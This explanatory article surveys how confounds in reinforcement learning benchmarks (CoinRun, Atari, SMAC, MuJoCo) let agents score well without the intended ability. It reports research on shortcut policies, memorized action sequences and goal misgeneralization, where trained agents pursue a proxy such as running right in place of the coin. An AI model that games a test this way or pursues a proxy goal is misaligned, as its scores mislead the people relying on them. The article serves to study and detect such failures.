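# Why confounds in popular reinforcement learning and agent benchmarks go unnoticed for years

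## What a benchmark confound is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run. Examples include video games, a simulated robot arm and, more recently, office and coding tasks for language models that use tools. A benchmark confound is a regularity in the test that lets a program score well without the ability the designers meant to measure. Several widely used benchmarks contained a confound for years before anyone published a test for it.

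### Agents, environments and levels

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the simulated world it acts in. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most methods share: the agent observes the state of the environment, applies an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. An observation may contain less than the full state, such as a camera image instead of the exact position of every object. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run, and many methods give later rewards somewhat less weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards.

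Most environments come in many versions, called levels, which might be different maps or starting layouts. Some benchmarks have a fixed list of levels, while others have a generator, a program that produces a new level from each random seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with 2^32 possible seeds, to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent trains on some levels and is tested on held-out levels, which it has never seen. Its score is the average return or success rate over the test levels.

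### What researchers infer from a score

Researchers use an average score over a few hundred test levels as evidence of something broader. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides this step into three inferences. Generalization goes from the score to expected performance on new data of the same kind. It is sound if the test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from a single distribution, and numerous enough. Extrapolation extends the conclusion to other benchmarks for the same task. Conceptualization extends it to the task itself, for example from a score on the ImageNet picture collection to skill at classifying images in general. Extrapolation and conceptualization both need further assumptions, and conceptualization requires, among other things, that the data adequately represent the task.

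A benchmark confound threatens what psychologists call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define this as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. Their review of 445 language model benchmarks found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity.

### A corridor with a coin

A toy game makes the problem exact. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. It sees the whole corridor and moves one cell left or right at each step, and the run stops when it reaches either end. Picking up the coin pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. The designers want to know whether an agent can find a coin and go to it. Their generator varies the length and the colours of the corridor, but it always puts the coin at the right end. (CoinRun has the same feature: its coin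 lies at the far right of every level.)

One policy, the seeker, looks for the coin and walks towards it, while another, the runner, walks right whatever it sees. Both collect the coin on every level the generator can produce, so both score 1.

A benchmark confound is a regularity in a test environment, a dataset or a grader (the code or model that decides whether an agent has completed a task) that lets an agent score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In the corridor, the confound is the coin's fixed position. A shortcut policy is a policy that scores well by using a confound, as the runner does. A separating level is a level on which the intended policy and a given shortcut policy earn different scores. A corridor with the coin at the left end is a separating level because the seeker earns 1 there and the runner earns 0.

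A regularity is a confound only relative to the ability that a benchmark is claimed to test. If the designers had advertised a test of running right, the runner would be a good solution. Similarly, a level separates a particular pair of policies, so a test set that detects the runner may miss another shortcut, such as walking towards the brighter wall.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) has the closest published counterpart, but it compares goals instead of policies. In its example of a mouse in a maze, the true goal is "go to the cheese" and the proxy is "go to the corner". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount.

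### How the gap in scores depends on separating levels

Suppose that a share q of the generator's levels are separating levels, and that on those levels the intended policy earns d more than the shortcut policy on average. On all other levels the difference is zero by definition. The expected gap between the two scores is therefore

(1 − q) × 0 + q × d = q × d.

In the corridor d is 1, and q is the share of levels with the coin on the left.

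| q | Seeker's expected score | Runner's expected score | Gap | Chance that 100 test levels include no separating level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | practically nil |

If the coin is on the left in half the levels (q = 0.5), anyone would notice that something is wrong with the runner. When q is only 0.02, the runner looks like a good agent that occasionally fails, and a tester needs about 150 levels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one left-hand coin.

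When q is zero, no number of test levels from the same generator can distinguish the policies, because both earn the same on every level. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes this point about the common practice of training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20%. The shortcut is equally present in both parts, so the test cannot detect it. All three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for generalization can hold in the corridor, and the runner will score 1 on new corridors, but that score does not show that it can find a coin. The benchmark cannot rank the two agents either, since the seeker and the runner tie at q = 0. This differs from ImageNet, where Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the ranking of models carries over well to other image collections even though absolute scores carry over poorly.

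In practice d is often smaller than the full reward, because a shortcut policy sometimes succeeds by luck. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin in CoinRun for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they computed how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident, and used that rate as a baseline. If the shortcut policy hit the coin by accident in 40% of separating levels, d would be 0.6, and the gap at q = 0.02 would shrink to 0.012.

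The product q × d is also the reward that an agent gives up in training by settling for the shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If training may fall short of the best possible return by as much as ε, and the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, then some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal. In the corridor with q = 0.02, a training run that ends within 0.02 of the optimum may produce the runner. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which policy training produces depends on which is easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues expect that proxies will tend to be easier because they may rest on simpler features or bring more frequent reward.

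### The forerunner: shortcut learning in datasets

Researchers who work with fixed collections of images and text had met the same problem under several names, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought the cases together. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Testing on scans from a new hospital exposes the shortcut, as the left-hand coin does.

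Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training data. Others also work on new data from the same distribution, and these include both shortcuts and the intended solution. Telling a shortcut from the intended solution requires data that differ systematically from the training set. They add that the choice of intended solution depends on who is judging, although people often have clear expectations. In the corridor, too, somebody has to judge that a level with the coin on the left is still the same game.

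### Four things that resemble a confound

An agent that memorizes its training levels does worse on others. Cobbe and colleagues measured this in CoinRun by training agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and testing them on new ones. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Held-out levels are the standard way to detect memorization, but they don't reveal a confound, because the runner scores 1 even on corridors it has never seen.

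The timer in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog is hard to classify as either a confound or an aid to memorization. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 47 levels of the game and found that it relied strongly on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. The timer resembles a confound because it goes up with progress on every level, but the right action at a given reading differs from level to level, so the agent has to memorize it. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, so testing on held-out levels does reveal part of the problem. The timer should probably count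 as a confound if the benchmark scores agents on their training levels, but if it uses held-out levels, most of what the timer offers is memorization.

Leakage is a fault in the split between training and test data, in which test items or copies of them appear in the training set. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found both leakage and a confound in a popular collection of real and fake news articles. The leakage affected 19.4% of the test documents in an ordinary random split, which also occurred word for word in the training set. The subject label was a confound because the real and fake articles had no subject labels in common, so a classifier that saw only the label reached a perfect score. Fresh test items from the same source would remove the leakage but leave the subject labels as informative as before.

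This rule of thumb is awkward to apply when the generator itself leaks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) note in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that producing each task from a seed makes it less likely that a model has memorized the exact item, but that contamination with the generator or its templates remains possible. For example, a language model trained on the corridor generator's code could learn that the coin is always on the right. No test level would have leaked, and fresh levels would not lower the model's score. By the rule of thumb this is a confound, even though the model gained its advantage in much the same way as it would have from a leaked answer.

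The reward in the corridor is correct, and the fault is in the levels. If the designers had instead rewarded the runner for touching the right-hand wall, the reward would have stated the wrong goal, and the runner would still earn full reward with the coin on the left because it would be doing exactly what they asked. Langosco and colleagues stress that training with the correct reward did not guarantee the right behaviour in their experiments. They call this result goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its reward expressed.

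A confound is harder to distinguish from a wrong reward when a program has to learn the reward first. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms down when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a program that learns a reward from them may treat "stabilizing the water" as the goal. An agent trained on this reward can then collect it by standing still anywhere. The recordings contained a confound for the program that learned the reward, and the agent was then trained on a wrong reward as a result. Both descriptions seem correct because they concern different stages of training.

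Random noise is the last of the four. Scores vary with which test levels are drawn and with chance events in training, and many researchers do not check by how much. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Testing on more levels averages out noise but does not remove the effect of a confound. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction about a test in which the models never varied the choice under study. They describe the effect as "non-identified, not merely low-powered", so a larger sample would not have helped.

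A small q blurs this line too. If the seeker and the runner each fail at random on one in ten of the levels they would otherwise solve, and q is 0.02, the seeker's expected score is 0.9 and the runner's is 0.882. That difference of 0.018 reaches twice its standard error only with about 2,400 independent test levels per policy. A test with 500 levels would include about ten that separate the two policies, but the difference in scores would usually look like chance. A researcher who already suspected the coin's position could examine those ten levels alone, and would see the seeker succeed on about nine and the runner on none.

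### Confounders in causal statistics

Statisticians use the related word "confounder" in a narrower sense. If one maker's trucks mostly drive on motorways and another's mostly in town, the type of route confounds a comparison of their fuel economy. Traditionally, a confounder was defined as a variable, fixed before the exposure (here, the make of truck), that is associated with the exposure and also with the outcome given the exposure. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that this definition is inadequate because controlling for some variables that fit it introduces bias instead of removing it. They define a confounder as a member of a set of variables that is sufficient to remove confounding but would no longer be sufficient if any member were dropped.

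Statisticians handle a confound by comparing like with like, here town trucks with town trucks, which is possible only if some of each maker's trucks drive in town. In the corridor with q = 0, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so there is nothing to compare. IUPAC's chemistry glossary entry for *confounding* includes a sense that fits benchmarks better: a relationship between the effects of causal factors in a set of data such that it is not logically possible to separate their contributions. Unlike epidemiologists, benchmark designers control the generator, so they can make the missing levels.

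In one case, the statistical sense applies directly to agents. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent's own policy can act as the confounder. In their maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later choose the goal of the same colour. Once it has learned to go up after green and down after purple, it can forget the signal and pick the right goal from its position alone. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, the agent slipped from one path to the other and its returns dropped. If the agent moved at random, its position would carry no information about the signal. Because the correlation comes from the agent's consistent behaviour, it is debatable whether the maze itself contains a confound. Without the ice, though, no run would distinguish this habit from a policy that remembers the colour. Suau and colleagues group some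 earlier findings with this one, including agents that rely on a timer or on their own previous actions in deterministic environments.

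## Environments where a memorized sequence of actions is enough

The runner in the corridor walks right whatever it sees. Its policy is open-loop, which means each action depends only on the time step, whereas a closed-loop policy also uses observations. The runner repeats one action, but an open-loop policy can also be a long and intricate list, such as all the joystick movements that win a video game. Such lists scored high on several popular benchmarks.

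### Why a fixed start and fixed rules are enough

In a deterministic environment, the current state and the action together fix the next state and the reward. If every run also begins in the same state s₀, a fixed list of actions can earn the optimal return without using a single observation. Recording the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on from one run of an optimal policy produces such a list, even if the policy uses every detail of what it observes. When the list is replayed from s₀, a₀ leads to the same s₁ as before, a₁ leads to the same s₂, and this continues to the end. Every reward is the same as in the original run, so the total return is too.

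If the optimal policy chooses some actions at random, its return is an average over several possible lists of actions, and at least one of those lists does no worse than the average. The argument also applies to teams. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) state in *SMACv2* that, under the same two conditions, some optimal joint policy depends only on the time step and each agent's identity.

Agents train and test on the same single level in such an environment, so there are no held-out levels to expose a memorized sequence of actions. Memorization therefore becomes a shortcut to a high score. Although a high-scoring sequence exists, a learner may not find it, and an agent that scores well may be using its observations instead.

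### Determinism in the Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in 2013, lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 console games. An agent generally receives only the video image, and the goal is to do well on as many games as possible without game-specific information. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues used the environment to present Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the games.

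*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the original console had no source of randomness and that the emulator is also deterministic in almost all games. The environment's code guarantees a single starting configuration by removing the slight variation in timers, registers and memory that resetting a game can introduce. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but together with the determinism it satisfies both conditions of the argument above.

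### The Brute

Some of the environment's developers built an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It works as follows.

1. The Brute treats the entire history of a run, meaning all actions and observations so far, as its current state. The histories form a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each new action adds a branch.
2. It plays a run and stores every history along the way, together with the rewards. In a deterministic game, one visit reveals everything about a step.
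3. When the run ends, it works backwards from the last step to the first. If action a after history h brought reward r and led to history h′, it sets q̂(h, a) = r + γ × max q̂(h′, b), where the maximum is over the next actions b and γ is the weight on later rewards. Untried actions count as minus infinity. The number q̂ is therefore the return of the best continuation found so far, and a lower bound on the best one possible.
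4. In the next run it follows the actions with the highest q̂, which amounts to replaying its best run. With a small probability ε it takes a random action instead and continues from there. It lowers ε at histories it has visited often, so more of the exploration happens late in a promising run.

Suppose the best run so far earned 300 points, and a random action halfway through leads to a run that earns 340. Step 3 carries the better result back to the root, and the Brute replays the new run from then on. If the random action had led to 250 points, the maximum at the branching point would have stayed the same and the Brute would have kept the old run.

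The tree includes observations, but in a deterministic game they add no information because the actions already determine them. The Brute cannot apply what it learned from one screen to a similar one. Machado and colleagues suggest that it does well anyway because, in most Atari games, single actions matter much less than the general purpose of the play.

In 2015 Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, but this result depends on the evaluation protocol. Machado and colleagues later ran the Brute for 50 million frames on five games and averaged its scores over the last 100 training episodes. It beat both learning methods in the comparison on Asterix and Space Invaders, lost to both on Beam Rider and Seaquest, and scored 1.1 on Freeway, where the others reached 32. Still, the Brute scored 6,909 points on Asterix even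 though it cannot interpret the screen, so a similar score from another program is weak evidence that the program can interpret it.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the environment, which they called sticky actions. Let a be the action that the agent chooses at time t, and Aₜ the action that the emulator executes. Then

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς,

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

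They set the stickiness ς, the probability that the emulator repeats the previous action on each frame, to 0.25. When an agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the new action starts k frames late with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). It starts at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% and two frames late 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than six milliseconds of play.

An agent that watches the screen can correct for such a delay, but one that replays a memorized list of actions cannot. Stickiness has an effect only when the action changes, so a list with 20 changes runs exactly as recorded with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first delay, an enemy may be in a different place, and the remaining actions may no longer work.

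The table gives the average scores of the Brute, DQN and a version of Sarsa, an older learning algorithm, with hand-designed visual features. The first number in each pair is for the deterministic game and the second is for sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
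| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score on every game. DQN barely relied on determinism. Its largest loss was 11%, on Asterix, a drop of 378 points that is smaller than the standard deviation of 420 between its deterministic trials. It scored slightly higher with sticky actions on Seaquest and Space Invaders. Sarsa lost between 1% and 19%. All three algorithms could have exploited determinism, but only the Brute depended on it, so these results give no reason to dismiss DQN's scores as memorization.

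Other learners did rely on determinism. Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of an agent with an evolved neural network on 61 games. One version had memorized its actions, and the other had trained with some random disturbance. The memorizing version did better when the games were deterministic but significantly worse under several mild kinds of randomness.

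A moderate drop in score under sticky actions is harder to interpret than a collapse. In *Dopamine*, a paper presenting a software framework for reinforcement learning research, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) ran DQN and its more elaborate successor Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions typically reduced the scores, although Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. The agents may have relied on exact timing, or the delays may have made the games harder.

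Castro and colleagues also compared four agents under their published settings, none of which included sticky actions, and under the framework's defaults, which do. On Seaquest, the C51 agent led by a wide margin under the published settings, but the IQN agent led under the defaults. This is weak evidence about the effect of determinism, because the defaults also changed the exploration rate and the rule for ending an episode.

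### Why random starts did not cure the problem

Before sticky actions, researchers tried to discourage memorization by varying the start of each episode. Mnih and colleagues began each test episode with a random number of "no-ops", time steps in which the agent does nothing. This defeats the simplest kind of memorized sequence, because it now begins at the wrong moment.

But the game is still deterministic after the start. With up to k no-ops, there are at most k + 1 starting states, or 31 for k = 30. An agent can store a list of actions for each and use the opening screen to choose between them. The Brute can do this without modification because different opening observations lead to different branches of its tree. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under this protocol, and that no-ops have no effect in Freeway.

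Nair and colleagues (2015) started episodes from points in a human's game instead. This puts the agent in more varied situations, but the rest of the game is still deterministic. It also makes scores hard to compare, because a full game of Pong can yield 21 points and an agent that starts late cannot reach that number.

Randomness throughout the run is more effective, but its form matters. Replacing some actions with random ones can ruin good play in a game such as Q\*bert, where the agent loses a life if it jumps off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the previous action may repeat, but an agent nearing the edge can switch to a no-op early and will probably stop in time. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, made each action last a random number of frames, but the agent could not react until the action ended. None of these methods addresses other shortcuts, such as reading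 the ball's position from the opponent's paddle in Pong.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The Atari environment was openly deterministic. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) had some randomness, which its designers counted among the benchmark's strengths.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each allied unit. Each agent observes only what lies within a fixed radius of its unit. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy, and the score is the share of battles won. The benchmark has 14 scenarios, or maps, each with its own armies and starting positions. Researchers may not change the map files, so that results stay comparable.

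A year later, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, listed eight features that SMAC shares with many real-world systems. One was stochasticity, or randomness in the environment, which they said arises because the enemy behaves differently from run to run and the time a unit must wait between shots varies.

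Both statements can be true of a benchmark that a fixed list of actions solves, because randomness makes observation necessary only if it changes which action is best. Ellis and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the 2020 paper, tested for this by training open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the agent's identity. They compared these with policies that received the usual observations plus the time step. They used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, but tried open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

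| Maps | Result of the open-loop policies |
|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but clearly below those with observations |
| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | Neither learned a good policy |

Most of the map names describe the armies. In 3s5z, three Stalkers and five Zealots fight an identical force, and in 5m_vs_6m, five Marines fight six. In corridor, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings.

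Overall, the policies with observations did significantly better, so SMAC did measure something a list of actions could not supply. But the difference was concentrated on certain maps and disappeared on the easy ones. A high average over all 14 maps could therefore come partly from battles where observations didn't help.

Open-loop MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but QMIX then found a good open-loop policy there. The failure on the four maps in the last row therefore does not prove that observations are necessary. A better search method might also find a good open-loop policy for corridor.

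However, the "open-loop" policies still received a list of the actions available at each step. In SMAC, a unit can attack only enemies within shooting range, so the list reveals which enemies are near. A policy that advances and then attacks as soon as an attack becomes available is reacting to the enemy's position. A policy that received only the timestep might have won fewer battles.

Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability*, illustrate why the time step is so informative. They ran 1,000 episodes on each of two SMAC maps with randomly acting agents and plotted the observations from the first five steps. The initial observations were very similar across episodes and could be distinguished from later ones by the time step alone. An agent that knows the time step therefore already knows much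 of what it could learn from the opening observations.

This may also complicate an earlier result. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a network with memory to learn the map 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers must alternately retreat and shoot for at least 100 time steps. The agents may have needed memory to recall what they had seen or only to count time steps, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

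### Predicting values with every feature hidden

Ellis and colleagues also examined the question using Q-values. A Q-value estimates the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation, and QMIX learns one for the whole team. If Q-values hardly depend on the observations, the observations probably matter little to the agent.

For each map, the researchers took three trained QMIX policies and recorded 8,192 episodes from each for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then set chosen features to zero and trained a new network to predict the original Q-values from the remaining features. When every feature of allies and enemies was hidden, the new network could use essentially only the time step.

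The root mean square error was below 10% of the average Q-value on all but two of the maps examined, 6h_vs_8z (12%) and 5m_vs_6m (21%). The missing features did not cause all of this error. On 5m_vs_6m, the error was already 14% with nothing hidden, so hiding everything added only about 7 percentage points, the largest increase on any SMAC map.

These figures are weaker evidence than the win rates. With everything hidden, the error was only 8% on corridor and 9% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, yet open-loop policies failed on both. This is probably because the recorded episodes all came from skilled policies, whose battles tend to unfold alike. Elapsed time then predicts how well a battle is going, but a small error in the value can still hide which of two actions is better.

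### Randomized teams and starting positions

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to remove the shortcut. Before each battle, the generator draws every unit from three types with fixed probabilities. Both sides get the same types, and if the enemy army is larger, the generator draws its extra units from the same distribution. Starting positions are also random. Either the allies appear at random places on one side of the map and the enemies mirror them, or the allies start in the centre and the enemies surround them along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with each unit's true ranges from the game, with a minimum attack range of 2.

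In SMACv2, an agent does not know in advance what kind of unit it will control or where it will start. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any map, even those where QMIX and ordinary MAPPO often won. SMACv2 still includes the list of available actions, but the list apparently was not enough for the open-loop policy to succeed. This makes it less likely that the list alone explains the earlier open-loop successes on SMAC.

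The experiment with hidden features is consistent with this. Hiding all the features raised the error by at least 12% of the average Q-value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on SMAC.

Phan and colleagues instead kept the original maps and added randomness. Their MessySMAC starts each episode with random steps, during which the enemy can already attack, and reverses the sign of the agents' measurements with a set probability. Win rates fell for every method they tested as they increased either kind of randomness. As with sticky actions, some of the fall may reflect a harder task rather than the loss of a shortcut. Unlike SMACv2, MessySMAC lets researchers compare results on the same map with and without randomness.

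### Walking without looking

Simulated walking is another task in which one would expect feedback to be essential. The MuJoCo physics simulator provides several standard tasks, in which an agent moves the joints of a simple body to make it travel forward. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, replaced the usual neural network with one oscillator per joint. The desired position of joint i at time t is

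qᵢ(t) = aᵢ × sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ a shift that sets the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, and all joints share these two speeds. Nothing in the formula depends on the body's state, so a program can compute the whole movement in advance. The researchers tuned the parameters with a general search method that uses only the total return of each episode.

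They compared the oscillators with three algorithms that train neural networks (SAC, PPO and DDPG) and with ARS, a random search over simple linear policies. Each method had a budget of one million steps, and the scores are averages over ten repetitions.

| Task | Oscillators | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 |
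| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 |

(The published PPO scores for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the standard error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

The oscillators had about a dozen adjustable parameters. On average, ARS had 7 times as many, PPO 800 times as many and SAC 27,000 times as many. The oscillators beat PPO on three of the five tasks, and on Swimmer they beat every other method. On the other four tasks, SAC scored between two and four and a half times as much as they did. A high score on HalfCheetah is therefore well above what this baseline can achieve, but a score of 2,000 there is little evidence that an agent uses its sensors.

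A conventional controller used each joint's actual position and speed to turn its desired position into a force, so the system as a whole was not entirely open-loop. Raffin and colleagues regard this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

It is also debatable whether the tasks contain a confound. The Brute's list of actions works only in an emulator that repeats itself exactly. The oscillators produce a rhythm, and this approach also worked outside the simulator. A real four-legged robot the size of a cat walked at 0.36 metres per second with an oscillator policy tuned in simulation, and at 0.04 with a policy trained with SAC, which had been faster in simulation. The oscillators are a legitimate solution if the tasks measure how fast a body can move over flat ground, but the regular ground and the absence of disturbances are a confound if researchers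 take the scores as evidence of balance or of reacting to the unexpected. When Raffin and colleagues applied random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, the oscillators performed worse.

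## Cues that always accompany the goal

An agent that uses its observations can still rely on the wrong part of them. If a cue accompanies the goal on every training level, following the cue earns as much reward as pursuing the goal, so the agent may learn to follow the cue instead.

### Why training cannot separate a cue from the goal

Suppose the designers of the corridor game gave a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end instead of for touching the coin. Because the coin is always at that end, every run would produce the same rewards at the same steps as before. A learning algorithm that starts from the same network and the same random numbers would therefore make the same updates and produce the same policy, whichever reward the designers had in mind.

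As long as the level generator keeps the coin at the right end, a reward for reaching the coin is identical to a reward for reaching the right end, even if the map, colours and enemies vary. More training levels therefore do not help, and more test levels cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right.

Training on varied levels can even make an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training levels diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that accompanies the true goal in training but not at test. Without that diversity, agents tend to memorize simple action sequences and fail when anything changes. A procedural generator that always pairs the same cue with the goal meets both conditions, although an agent may still learn the intended goal.

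### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues stated openly in 2018 that the character in CoinRun starts on the far left and the coin on the far right. Their generator picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences the number of sections in a level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. With unlimited training levels, their agents with the stronger of two standard networks solved 98.1% of training levels and 98.3% of test levels. This closed the gap between training and test performance that the benchmark was built to measure, but the coin was at the far right in both sets.

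The same paper contains a game without this pairing. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered randomly across the platforms, and an agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to find them all. Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on it to confirm that small training sets lead to overfitting, but they did not use it to find out what the CoinRun agents were pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues tested this directly. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agents saw only the current image and had no memory. They got a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the run, and no other reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The trained agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

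Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end in training missed it less often than the invisible-coin baseline, which shows how often an agent that could not see the coin would have missed it. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, though not enough to change the usual result.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of the levels, the agents missed the coin far less often at test, and larger percentages reduced the misses further.

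That is a strong response to a small incentive, because an agent that always runs right would lose at most 2% of the available reward on such a training set. (Minimax-regret training, the remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose, concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short.)

However, 2% of a training run is a lot of experience. In the 2018 study, agents met about 2 million levels in 256 million steps. At that pace, 2% of a 200-million-step run would be about 31,000 episodes with a randomly placed coin. Levels that separate the cue from the goal can therefore have a large effect on what an agent learns, even when they are too rare to show up in a test average.

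The 98% scores come from the original CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2018, and the 2% result from the version Langosco and colleagues used, which is part of Procgen, a later suite of procedurally generated games. The two versions are easy to mix up. For example, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2018 paper when describing the experiment with the moved coin. The coin is at the right end in both versions, so the main point is unaffected, but the estimate of 31,000 runs assumes that runs are about equally long in both.

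### The right or the wall?

The coin in the training levels stood next to a wall, so "move right" and "go to the wall" were also impossible to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

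PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's learning. Here the two had learned different cues. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin used to be, yet the actor kept going. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

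A researcher who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Finding a cue inside a trained agent therefore does not show that the cue controls its behaviour.

### Mazes, keys and chests

CoinRun's coin placement was part of the benchmark. In their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues modified Procgen games to create the pairings. These experiments demonstrate how agents learn but are not evidence of flaws in the original games. In the standard Maze game, for example, the cheese the agent has to find is placed at random.

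| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Usual behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, first variant | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Went to the upper right corner |
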